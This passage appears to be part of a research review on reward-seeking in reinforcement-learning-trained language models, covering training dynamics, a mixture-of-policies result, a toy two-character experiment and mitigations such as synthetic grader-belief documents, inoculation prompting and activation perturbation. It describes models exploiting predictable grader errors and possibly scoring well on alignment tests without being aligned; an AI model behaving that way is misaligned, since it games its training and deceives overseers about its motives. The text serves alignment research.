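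In the post's simulations, greater diversity allowed reward-seeking to prevail from a lower starting probability. This requires reward-seeking to be more skilled on average than local strategies and to transfer at least as well, and neither is certain. One commenter suggested that context-specific drives might be easier to learn from, and another pointed out that arithmetic also generalises across tasks without being a form of reward-seeking.

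Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can design interventions that address the cause.

### Separating reward from intent

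Trying to do what the developers intended also works across environments, so training on diverse environments should favour it over local habits too. Reward-seeking gets more reward than following the developers' intent if a grader makes mistakes that the model can predict, but the two strategies get the same reward if graders are always right.

Even then, training may change the balance. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) analyses a model that behaves as a mixture of fixed policies, where RL changes only how often it uses each. It proves that policies earning less than the maximum reward eventually disappear, and that among those earning the maximum, the one that starts out most common keeps growing relative to the others.

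Suppose a model initially follows the developers' intent in 30% of its attempts, seeks reward in 10% and fails in the other 60%, and that the first two policies always succeed. Under the paper's equations, the ratio of intent-following to reward-seeking starts at 3 to 1 and rises to about 8 to 1 when failures have fallen to 10%, and to about 24 to 1 when they have fallen to 1%. If the starting shares were swapped, reward-seeking would gain just as much. Early training therefore matters, as it did for the maze agents. But if reward-seeking earned even slightly more reward than following intent, it would eventually take over in this model despite a good start.

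The researchers also built a small language model that mixed two characters. "Alice" answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, and "Bob" did the opposite. RL on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and reduced accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions differed only in their marks. Because the researchers built this mixture deliberately, the experiment shows that RL can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but not that it usually does.

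The most promising way to address reward-seeking is to create situations in which reward and intent require different actions. This is harder than moving the coin in CoinRun, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will produce whatever behaviour the developers reward in the new environment. Adding environments with better grading stops a reward-seeker from earning more reward than a model that follows the developers' intent, but it doesn't make the reward-seeker earn less than that model.

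However, the model's beliefs about the grader can be wrong, which offers a way to separate reward-seeking from following the developers' intent. Developers could use synthetic documents to teach a model that the grader rewards finishing at any cost, then actually reward honesty. A reward-seeker would break its promise and lose reward, while a model that followed the developers' intent would keep its promise. Højmark and colleagues used such documents to measure reward-seeking, so using them for training is an extrapolation. The likely weakness is that the model could learn what the grader really rewards and continue to seek reward. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern about alignment training in general, which may change a model's beliefs about what is rewarded without changing its preferences.

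Another approach is to ask for the unwanted trait in the training prompt, so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a language model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction that asked for only one of those traits. When the instruction asked for Spanish, the trained model responded to a neutral prompt in capitals but mostly not in Spanish. The two traits always occurred together in the examples, so only the instruction distinguished them. The method required no new environment, but someone had to know which trait was unwanted.

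Developers could address reward-seeking by telling a model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in that setting. A model that follows instructions would then exploit it too and earn as much reward as a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes this as a way to help aligned motivations fit the training almost as well as possible. The method, called inoculation, removes the instruction-following model's disadvantage but doesn't penalise reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues note that it helps only partly and can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

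Rewarding good traits may also help. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that mixing a small fraction of examples that reward beneficial traits into ordinary RL data improved alignment in situations those examples didn't cover. This is encouraging, but a reward-seeker could also do well on alignment tests if it recognised which answers score well. Repeating the measurements after instilling opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards would help to distinguish better alignment from reward-seeking.

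Concept perturbation could help here if researchers found a clean direction for "what the grader rewards". They could vary the activation along that direction while still rewarding the intended action, so that relying on this concept would not help the model earn reward. Uniform perturbation would not do this, because it would also disturb the model's representation of the developers' intent. Even targeted perturbation could do damage, since a model may need to think about grading, for example when a student asks how an examiner will mark an essay. GRASP would preserve those existing uses while limiting new ones, but only if its method of finding a direction picked out reward-seeking and not the skill that RL was meant to teach.
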